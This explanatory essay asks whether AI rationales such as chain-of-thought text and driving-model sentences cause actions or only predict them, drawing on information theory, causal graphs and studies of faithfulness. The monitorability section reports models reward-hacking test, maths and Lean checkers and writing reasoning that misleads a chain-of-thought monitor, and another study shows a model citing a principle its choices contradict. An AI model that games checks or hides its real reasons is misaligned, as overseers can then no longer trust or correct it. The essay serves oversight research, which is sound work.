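# Can a rationale carry information about an action without having caused it?

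## Rationales, actions and the two questions an overseer asks

Many AI systems now give reasons for what they do. Language models, which are programs that generate text, often write out their working before they answer. Some robots and self-driving cars generate a sentence or two about the scene and their plan before they move. This text is a rationale, and what the system outputs or does (an answer, a steering command, a path along the road) is its action. People read rationales to predict, check and correct these systems. Any person or program that does this is an overseer.

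A car generates the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and then slows down. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* and read two claims into it: that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian was a cause of the slowing.

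An overseer might want to know what the car will do, or why it did what it did. The sentence is a good guide to what the car will do so long as cars that generate it do in fact slow down, and someone waiting at the kerb needs nothing more. An engineer needs to know why the car slowed. Suppose it slowed because the vehicle in front braked, and the sentence mentioned the pedestrian because pedestrians and slowing went together in the training data. The sentence was true of the scene, and the car slowed as announced. But if there is a pedestrian and no vehicle in front the next morning, an overseer who took the sentence for the reason will expect braking that may not come. The rest of the discussion depends on whether an answer to "what will it do?" also answers "why did it do that?"

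In at least one real system, the rationale seems to predict the action well, but there is little evidence that it causes the action. Manalu and colleagues found that in 202 scenes where the text of the driving model AutoVLA committed it to the left or the right, the path ended on the stated side 187 times. In a separate test, they replaced the model's decision sentence with one from another scene that stated a different decision. On average, the path moved only about a centimetre more than it did under a harmless rewording. A freer rewrite of the decision moved it about 20 centimetres, while blanking the cameras moved it more than two metres.

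Knowing why a model acted is especially useful to safety researchers. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that if explanations are faithful to a model's inner workings, overseers could scan them for racial bias, deception or power-seeking. Such a scan is much less useful if the explanation did not shape the action, because a model could then make a biased decision and give an unbiased explanation for it.

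### How the text comes to precede the action

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, picks one and appends it. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model generates in this way before its final answer. For example, if a user asks what twelve pens cost at three for £2, the model may generate "twelve is four lots of three, and four times two is eight" before it generates "£8".

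*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the process as a product of two probabilities. With X for the input (everything the system receives before it writes or acts), R for the rationale and A for the action, it reads:

p(R, A | X) = p(R | X) · p(A | X, R)

The upright bar means "given". In the first factor, the model generates its text from the prompt. In the second, it generates the answer from both the prompt and the text. The difficulty starts with that second X, because the question about pens is still available to the model, word for word, when it produces "£8". Transformers, the usual kind of language model, compute each new token using attention, a mechanism that can draw on all earlier tokens, including the prompt. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) had to add a special mask to stop answer tokens from drawing directly on the prompt.

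A vision-language-action model does the same with motion. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes driving models as having a backbone that processes images and language and an action head that turns the backbone's internal representation into movement. The head may output words such as "turn left", numbers for steering and throttle, or a series of points for the car to pass through. Robot models have a similar layout. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) describes an image encoder, a text-generating core that may write a chain of thought, and a last stage that produces motor commands.

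NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the company's driving model, which orders its sequence as camera images, the car's recent motion, reasoning text, and then a trajectory of 64 points at ten per second. Each element depends on all those before it, so the images can affect the trajectory both directly and through the text. NVIDIA lists readable rationales and possible run-time safety checks among the advantages of including the text. In other designs, the text cannot affect the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their experiments because its planning head does not take the generated reasoning as an input.

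A rationale can precede an action and predict it without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives a standard example of this pattern, taken from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a barometer's mercury falls shortly before a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. A rationale can cause an action only if it is written first, and for Siegel and colleagues this order is only a minimum condition for the action to depend on the text. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model's decision can follow perfectly from its intermediate text even though the model reached it by a shortcut from the input that happens to agree with the text. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) describe the contrast as a model generating its action "through the trace rather than alongside it",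 where the trace is the reasoning text.

### Counting bits

To measure how well a rationale predicts an action, researchers borrow from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome:

H(A) = Σ p(a) · log₂(1/p(a))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes a, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

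Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

Here H(A | R) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once R is known. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin out of sight and writes the result on a slip of paper. Reading the slip removes your 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, so the slip and the coin share 1 bit of information. If Ann miscopies one toss in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the slip carries 0.53 bits. If she ignores the coin and writes whatever she likes, the slip carries no information about the toss.

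Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, note two properties of mutual information that matter for rationales. It registers any statistical dependence, whereas ordinary correlation captures only linear relationships. It is also symmetric: I(R; A) equals I(A; R). You can learn as much about the coin from the slip as about the slip from the coin, even though the coin caused the slip, so the number of bits doesn't show the direction of causation.

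Often the overseer already has the input and wants to know what the rationale adds. The relevant quantity is then conditional mutual information, in the words of *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) what one learns about one variable from another "when you already know" a third:

I(R; A | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, R)

Suppose Ann tosses a coin and writes the result on a slip, and Ben copies the result from the coin onto a second slip. The two slips share 1 bit of information. But for someone who saw the coin, Ann's slip adds nothing about Ben's, so the conditional mutual information given the coin is zero. For an AI system, conditioning on the prompt or camera images similarly measures how much the rationale adds about the action for an overseer who already has those inputs.

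### Arrows, seeing and doing

Measuring information in bits doesn't show what caused what, so researchers draw causal graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first is a direct cause of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains this as meaning, roughly, that the first makes a difference to the second by some process that does not run through any other variable in the graph. Ann's slip and Ben's have no arrow between them, but each has an arrow from the coin, their common cause.

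A system that receives an input, writes a rationale and then acts has a graph with up to three arrows:

- X → R: the input shapes the text.
- X → A: the input shapes the action directly.
- R → A: the text shapes the action.

Jia and colleagues draw this graph for language models and treat X → A as a shortcut around the reasoning. A reader of a chain of thought tends to picture a path from X through R to A, which *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes as the expected structure of correct logical and mathematical reasoning. In most current designs all three arrows are possible, and it takes experiments to find out how much each contributes to a particular action. The graph may also need another node for an internal state or random draw that affects both R and A and that the overseer never sees.

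An intervention tests an arrow by setting a variable to a chosen value from outside. This overrides whatever normally determines the variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill. The flame normally depends on the gas supply and the igniter, but someone could fix it at low by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. The meat then cooks as it would over any low flame, and the gas knob stays where it was. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrows out of it.

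The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this operation its usual notation, do(R = r), to distinguish it from observing that R equals r. In the example of the slips, if you see that Ann's reads "heads", you can be certain that Ben's does too. If you instead erase what Ann wrote and write "heads" yourself, the probability that Ben's slip reads "heads" is still one half. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general case. When two effects copy a common cause that takes the value 1 with probability p, seeing a 1 in one effect makes a 1 in the other certain, while setting the first to 1 leaves the probability of a 1 in the other at p.

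For a rationale r, p(A | R = r) is how often the action occurs in the record when the system generated r, and p(A | do(R = r)) is how often it would occur if somebody replaced whatever the system had generated with r. An experimenter can make this replacement in a language model by deleting its chain of thought, pasting in a different one and letting the model continue from there. A log of past rationales and actions gives the first quantity directly, but getting the second from the log requires further assumptions about what else might have made the rationales and actions match.

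### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual starting point in language processing, distinguishes two properties of explanations that the field had tended to conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A component that learns from human-written explanations to generate text about another model's decisions will tend to produce plausible explanations, but nothing in its construction guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because it encourages unfounded confidence.

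They also argue that an explanation's usefulness does not prove it is faithful. They describe a fictional system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its output. It is designed to highlight random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. The highlights carry information about whether to believe the output, but they never truthfully show how the model arrived at it.

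Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would ever be strictly faithful and wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, but they left the formal definition to others. Subhash, Chen and colleagues found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that papers in this field use the same term for different quantities. "Faithful" is one such term. Some authors require that a rationale help an observer predict the system (simulatability), some that altering the rationale would alter the action, and some that the input's effect on the action pass through the rationale. A rationale can meet the first standard and fail the other two, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

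### A robot at a fork

We can compare these definitions using a much simpler machine than a self-driving car. A delivery robot in a hospital comes to a fork in the corridor. Both branches lead to the same ward, both are equally long and empty, and nothing in the robot's instructions favours either. Its screen shows "I am going left", and it goes left. On about half of its trips, the screen shows "I am going right" and it goes right instead. The screen has always matched the direction the robot took.

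A nurse who glances at the screen knows which way to step aside, but it is harder to tell why the robot went left. The map and the camera images favour neither branch, so something inside the robot must have broken the tie. The route planner may have drawn a random number and sent the result to both the wheels and the screen, or the text generator may have happened to produce the word "left", which the motion controller then followed. Even a year of recordings of the screen and the corridor would look the same in both cases.

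## Definitions that ask whether the rationale predicts the action

The least demanding definition of faithfulness requires only that the rationale predict the action. I(R; A) measures this as the number of bits by which reading the rationale reduces uncertainty about the action. The hospital robot goes left on half its trips and always goes in the direction shown on its screen, so it scores 1 bit, the highest possible, whether the word on the screen steered the wheels or one random draw set both. This measure suits an overseer who has only the text, such as an analyst with a log of a car's rationales but no video.

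I(R; A) also counts information that the overseer may already have. Suppose a car meets red and green lights equally often, stops at every red, drives on at every green, and always generates a sentence naming the colour. I(R; A) is 1 bit, but a passenger who can see the light learns nothing from the sentence about whether the car will stop. Conditioning on the input X excludes this information. The light determines the action, so H(A | X) is 0, and therefore I(R; A | X) is 0. At the robot's fork, the corridor doesn't indicate which direction the robot will take, so the screen still provides 1 bit after conditioning.

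A conditional score of 0 doesn't show that the rationale had no effect on the answer. Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, but a user can set them to pick the most probable token every time. The prompt then fixes the chain of thought, and the two together fix the answer, so I(R; A | X) must be 0, even if the model could never have reached the answer without writing out the steps. The formula assumes an observer who can work out from any prompt exactly what the model will do, and who would therefore learn nothing from the steps. Real overseers can't do this and may learn a lot from the text, which is a reason to measure what a rationale adds for a particular, limited observer.

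### Simulatability and leakage

A system is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. To score a rationale, a researcher asks the observer to predict the action twice, from the input alone and from the input plus the rationale, and takes the difference in accuracy:

gain = Acc(A | X, R) − Acc(A | X)

If an observer (a person or another model) predicts the action correctly 60% of the time without the rationale and 75% of the time with it, the gain is 15 percentage points. This gain is closely related to conditional mutual information. When an ideal observer is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true action, its average gain is exactly I(R; A | X).

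A rationale can have a high gain simply because it reveals the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage, where a label is the output a classifier picks. In one of their examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death or exhaustion. A model's explanation was that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer can match "exhausted" to "exhaustion" without learning anything about why the model chose that option.

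Throwing out the leaking explanations would leave very little. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in a dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in one on inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They therefore sorted the explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer, in their case a small language model called T5, can name the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the average of the gains in the two groups, with equal weight for each:

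LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Adjusting for leakage changed the results considerably. With one model's explanations of the inference task, the observer predicted 93.7% of the model's answers, but the LAS was −15.8 points because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead. Human explanations scored 4.3 on inference and 14.7 on commonsense, while the best model scored 6.7 and 10.3. That model wrote an explanation to fit each possible answer, then chose among them. In general, models that wrote explanations to fit a given answer outscored otherwise similar models that wrote them from the question alone. The crowdworkers who rated the explanations seemed to like leakage. Their ratings didn't follow the LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer.

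The LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, so if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. *RORA* (2024), a later proposal for scoring rationales, points out that the LAS is undefined when all of them leak.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to separate new information from restatement. For each question and answer, they built a vacuous rationale, B, which merely joins the two into a sentence. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", B is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is what the real rationale adds to B:

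I_V(R → A | B) = H_V(A | B) − H_V(A | R, B)

V is the family of models that make the prediction, and H_V is the uncertainty left for the best model in that family. If V contained every possible function, the measure would be ordinary conditional mutual information, but with V limited to models that someone can train, it measures the information a limited observer can use. A rationale that only restates the answer scores about 0, one that adds support scores above 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0. On a set of commonsense questions, the vacuous sentences scored quite high on LAS and, as intended, low on REV.

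However, *RORA* objects that because B contains the answer, H_V(A | B) is close to 0, so a rationale has little uncertainty left to reduce. The score is also hard to use for studying a particular model, because Chen and colleagues trained their predictors on correct answers and human-written explanations. It therefore measures whether a text supports an answer in the way that human explanations do, and a model could score well by inventing a good argument for a decision it made on other grounds.

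Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, looked at the link between answer and explanation within a single model. Their concern was that a large network might learn to answer and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills. They ran two tests on versions of T5 that generate both:

- *Robustness equivalence.* They added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's internal encoding of the question. If the answer and the explanation are linked, they should break down at about the same noise level. Asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20 it lost the answer, and the explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger".
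- *Feature importance agreement.* They identified the input words that most affected the answer, masked them, retrained the model, and checked whether the explanations got worse by more than they did after random masking. They also did the reverse, starting from the words that most affected the explanation.

The models passed both tests on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tested properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In their set-up, the models generated the answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. The same network produced both from the same question, and this common cause is enough to pass both tests.

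### Predicting answers to similar questions

Leakage is a problem because the observer has to predict the same answer that the rationale explains. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the observer that answer and ask it to predict the model's answer to a different question. They hold that reading a faithful explanation should make an observer better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs.

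Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, answers that the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives the description, the answer and a new description that differs in one or two respects, such as the patient's age. It predicts the first model's answer to the new description, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then give the new description to the first model and compare its answer with the two predictions.

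Mayne and colleagues took both descriptions from real datasets. Earlier researchers had often made the second input by inserting random words into the first or having a language model edit it, which could produce irrelevant or medically inconsistent cases. The seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and each provided 1,000 pairs of questions. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the answers and explanations. Five models, four of which were also among the eighteen, made the predictions.

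The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (Acc with explanation − Acc without) / (1 − Acc without)

For Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. That is 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, so the NSG is 36.5%, the highest of the 18. The lowest was 11.0%, for the smallest Qwen model. The NSG also varied widely by subject. Across all models, it was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model scored −30.4% because its explanations made the predictors less accurate.

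Mayne and colleagues classed about 6% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which is strong evidence against the stated principle. Readers could not have learned this from the original explanation. A minority of prediction errors arise because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the actual figure was 35.6%.

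The argument from these results to faithfulness can be set out in steps:

1. A model's answers to similar questions follow from the same decision-making criteria.
2. A faithful explanation reveals those criteria.
3. Someone who knows the criteria can predict the answers to similar questions better than someone who has seen only one answer.
4. So a faithful explanation improves such predictions.
5. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it improves such predictions.
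6. Models' explanations of their own answers do improve them, so they are to some extent faithful.

Step 5 equates predicting with explaining. It is the converse of step 4 and doesn't follow from it, since an explanation might improve predictions without revealing the criteria. Suppose a model approves loans purely by postcode but always cites the applicant's income. Income and postcode change together in 80% of the test pairs, and only one of them changes in the rest. A predictor who believes the explanation will be right 80% of the time. If the predictor would have been right half the time without it, the NSG is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 60%, even though the explanation names the wrong factor. If only one of the two changed in every pair, the predictor would always be wrong and the NSG would be −100%. The score therefore depends heavily on which similar questions the researchers choose,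 as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge.

Mayne and colleagues also concede that better prediction alone doesn't confirm that an explanation contains the true criteria, because any plausible text might help. To test this, they replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

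But explanations from other models did almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Across the five families, other models' explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. The models that wrote them had no access to the inner workings of the model being explained, and their text played no part in producing its answer. Perhaps models with similar training use similar criteria, in which case one model's explanation may happen to be accurate for another. Part of the gain also seems to come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change when it doesn't. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35% of cases without an explanation and 18% with one.

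The remaining few points are decent evidence of self-knowledge, but not that the explanation caused the answer. Mayne and colleagues don't need it to have done so, since a person can give a true account of a decision after making it. They randomized whether models gave the answer or the explanation first. In a separate comparison using the Qwen models, the chain of thought, which always precedes the answer, helped predictors less than the explanation written for the user. The chain of thought was also five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

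### Monitoring and mutual information

Some overseers want to predict only one property of an action, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning to detect such properties. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) worked out how much such a monitor can gain from the reasoning.

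Their causal graph has all three arrows between prompt, reasoning and action (X → R, X → A and R → A) and adds a variable, Y, for the property the monitor checks for. Arrows run from X and A to Y because the prompt and the action together determine the property.

Let δ be the gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning, meaning the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning minus that of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

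0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; R | X))

with the information in nats, a unit worth about 1.44 bits. The proof is short. The best monitor always guesses the most probable value of Y, so its chance of being right is the probability of that value. Reading the reasoning changes the probabilities of the different values, and the top probability can't rise by more than the total of all the changes. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that total to √(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaged over prompts and reasoning, the KL divergence here is exactly I(Y; R | X). The square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots, which gives the bound.

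If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about whether the program cheats, reading it can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. At 0.125 nats the limit is 50 points, which is the most anyone can gain over a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. The bound can therefore show that a nearly uninformative chain of thought can't support a good monitor, but it doesn't guarantee that an informative one will.

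Anwar and colleagues then ask whether it is enough for the reasoning to be informative about the action in general. They split that information into two parts:

I(A; R | X) = I(Y; R | X) + I(A; R | Y, X)

The first term on the right is information about the property, and the second is everything else that the reasoning reveals about the action. If the left side is 0, so is the first term, and the reasoning doesn't help the monitor. The reasoning must therefore carry some information about the action, but that isn't sufficient, because all of the information may be in the second term. For example, a chain of thought might reveal that a program will use a loop and short variable names, but not whether the program cheats.

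The condition also doesn't depend on how the information got there. A task that the model can't do without written reasoning will satisfy it, but Anwar and colleagues remark that reasoning can also satisfy the condition when it explains the output post hoc or contains excerpts of it. They assume an arrow from the reasoning to the action in their graph, but their proofs use only the probabilities and the fact that Y depends on nothing besides the prompt and the action. The same bound would hold if a hidden common cause produced both the reasoning and the action.

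Real monitors are less accurate than the ideal one for two reasons. The *information gap* is the monitor's error in predicting the action from the reasoning, for instance because it misreads the text. The *elicitation error* is its error in judging whether a given action has the property, for instance because nobody defined cheating clearly. Anwar and colleagues measure each as an average KL divergence and show that the loss of accuracy is at most the square root of twice the sum of the two. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, because the monitor and the monitored model interpret the text the same way. For current models, they expect elicitation error to be the larger problem.

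### Mutual information as a training reward

Since the amount of information depends on the model that writes the reasoning, developers can try to increase it. Anwar and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Their model made 16 attempts at each prompt. An attempt earned a larger reward the more probable its answer was given its own chain of thought, compared with the average across all 16 chains of thought.

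The experiments used three main tasks, each with a loophole. In the first, the model wrote short Python programs and saw two of the three tests, so it could earn the task reward by writing code that worked only for those two. In the second, it solved hard mathematics problems with a checker that accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the third, it translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and got credit for anything that compiled, including trivial statements. A monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether the model was exploiting the loophole. In some runs, the model also earned a reward when the monitor judged it honest, which encouraged reasoning that looked innocent.

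The table gives the results Anwar and colleagues report for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models at the end of training. "Hacking" is the share of answers that passed the flawed check but failed the true one.

| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Hacking | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Python | Task + monitor | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Python | Task + monitor + information | 89% | 12% | 71% |
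| Mathematics | Task only | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor + information | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Lean | Task only | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Lean | Task + monitor + information | 51% | 26% | 23% |

In mathematics and Lean, the reasoning became misleading even when nothing rewarded the model for fooling the monitor. Rewarding the model for a clean verdict made the reasoning more misleading. The information reward sharply reduced hacking in all three tasks, without anyone labeling which answers were hacks. Anwar and colleagues found a similar pattern with several other models.

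The accuracy column is harder to interpret because it depends on how common hacking is. In the task-only Python runs, the estimated information between reasoning and answer was close to zero, yet the monitor was right 92% of the time. A monitor that called every answer a hack would have been right 96% of the time. After training with the information reward, a monitor that never flagged a hack would have been right about 88% of the time in Python, 99% in mathematics and 74% in Lean. The real monitor scored 89%, 94% and 51%. These figures show that the model mostly stopped hacking and that the monitor's judgement no longer collapsed, but they don't show that reading the reasoning beat a constant guess by much, if at all.

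A model can earn the information reward by copying the answer into its reasoning, which is leakage again. In Lean, 53% of chains of thought contained the complete final answer, compared with none when the model trained on the true reward. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to drafting, since the model sometimes revised the statement before giving its final answer. When they deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every task. They also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, although a judge model found an explicit attempt to game the grader in only about 1%.

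The information reward worked less well in a further task with simple equations, where the reward for fooling the monitor conflicted directly with honest reasoning. In one run with a smaller model, the information estimate was the highest of all, but the monitor couldn't interpret the text, and the model also did badly at the equations. The reward measures information that the model itself can use, which may be more than an overseer can get from the text.

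These experiments come closer to testing causation than the formula I(R; A | X) might suggest. To compute the reward, the program gives the model the reasoning from another attempt, keeps the prompt the same, and measures the probability of the original answer. This is an intervention on the rationale. A standard language model also samples each token separately, using only the preceding text, so once the prompt is fixed, no hidden draw can set both the reasoning and the later answer, as one might in the hospital robot. If the information is positive, something in the text affects the answer.

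The part of a rationale that causes the action may not be the reasons it gives. Suppose a model faces a multiple-choice question and happens to begin its chain of thought with "I would go for B". It then writes three sentences in favour of B and answers "B". In other attempts, it happens to begin with C or D and argues for that option instead. Each answer is much more probable after its own chain of thought than after the others, so the information reward is high. The opening words cause the answer, but the three sentences of argument play no part in choosing it.

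## How a rationale can predict an action it did not cause

A rationale can carry information about an action without having caused it, as the hospital robot example shows. Suppose the robot's route planner breaks the tie at the fork by tossing a fair electronic coin, D, and sending the result down two separate cables. One runs to the screen, which shows "I am going left" or "I am going right", and the other runs to the wheels. The input X (the map, the camera images and the instruction) is the same on every trip, so all the variation in the message and the turn comes from the coin.

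For a nurse who knows X, I(R; A | X) is still 1 bit because the screen removes all her uncertainty about the direction.

Now a technician unplugs the screen's cable and types in the message herself. The wheels still follow the coin, so the robot goes left half the time whatever she types:

P(A = left | X, do(R = left)) = P(A = left | X, do(R = right)) = ½

The screen gives the nurse all the information there is to have about the direction, and it has no effect on the direction.

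An imperfect match still provides information. If a loose connection makes the screen show the wrong direction on 5% of trips, reading it leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty and so provides 0.71 bits, even though the technician's typing still has no effect on the direction.

### Why more recordings don't help

In a second robot, the coin sets the screen and the wheels' controller reads the screen. The graph is a chain, D → R → A, instead of a fork with arrows from D to both R and A. The controller misreads the screen on 5% of trips.

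| | Fork | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows left, robot goes left | 47.5% of trips | 47.5% of trips |
| Screen shows left, robot goes right | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Screen shows right, robot goes right | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Screen shows right, robot goes left | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| I(R; A \| X) | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Robot goes left after the technician types "left" | 50% | 95% |

The two robots differ only in the last row, which recordings of ordinary trips do not contain. Recording a million more trips would make the estimate of the 47.5% more precise but would not help determine how a robot is wired.

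This holds for any system, however complex its text. If a system's rationales influence its actions, an engineer could build an imitation that draws each rationale and action as a pair, with the same probabilities, then displays the rationale and performs the action. Its transcripts would follow the same distribution, but its rationales would have no effect on its actions. Conversely, the product rule splits the distribution of any fork into p(R | X) · p(A | X, R), so an engineer could build a system that writes a rationale with the first probability and then uses it to choose an action with the second. Any measure computed from transcripts of X, R and A alone, including mutual information, simulatability and a monitor's accuracy, must therefore be the same for the original system and its counterpart.

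An overseer who knows more than the transcripts can sometimes tell the fork from the chain. With the faulty robots, a log of the coin would help, because in the fork the wheels match the coin even when the screen is wrong, while in the chain the screen always matches the coin and the wheels sometimes don't. If every copy is perfect, the coin, screen and wheels always agree, and the log is no help. Knowing how the system works can also help, since nothing in a standard language model can act as a hidden coin once the prompt is fixed. But an overseer who sees only part of the prompt, or who pools answers to many prompts, still faces the original problem, because the prompt can then act as the coin.

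*Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same two structures to language models. In the causal chain, the instruction leads to a chain of thought, which leads to the answer. In the common-cause structure, the model has a latent belief about the answer and writes the chain of thought as an explanation to suit it. Other researchers can sometimes detect such a belief inside a model before it writes anything. After tests on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, the paper concludes that language models most likely mix reasoning and explaining.

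### Common cause: people explaining their own choices

Psychologists found this problem in people long before it arose with machines. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people explain their choices, they often work out what would plausibly have influenced someone in their position and report that, without consulting any memory of how they chose.

In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

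A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows measured how well such explanations match the truth. Women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors between readers: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, intelligent, flexible and sympathetic to clients she seemed, then reported how much each factor had influenced them. The researchers calculated the true effect of each factor by comparing the ratings of different groups. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would affect their view of someone.

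The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the observers' guesses and the true effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no match.

| Judgement | Reports and observers' guesses | Reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that readers and observers both relied on common beliefs about what influences people. This explains the odd result on intelligence. The common belief that good credentials are a sign of intelligence shaped both the readers' ratings and their later reports about those ratings, so the two agreed. The reports can't have caused the ratings, because they came afterwards, but they were a nearly perfect guide to what did. So were the guesses of observers who hadn't read the file (0.98). For liking, other things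 influenced the ratings while the reports still followed the common belief, so the two no longer agreed.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Mayne and colleagues applied much the same standard to language models by swapping explanations between model families.

The main criticism, made by Ericsson and Simon in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), is that people could answer many of the questions without trying to remember how they had decided, and often had to answer too long after the event. Some questions were about things nobody could have remembered. For example, a woman who read about the spilled coffee never rated the same applicant without the spill, so she had no comparison in memory to report. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller reanalysed the job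 study and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the stockings experiment tested whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself.

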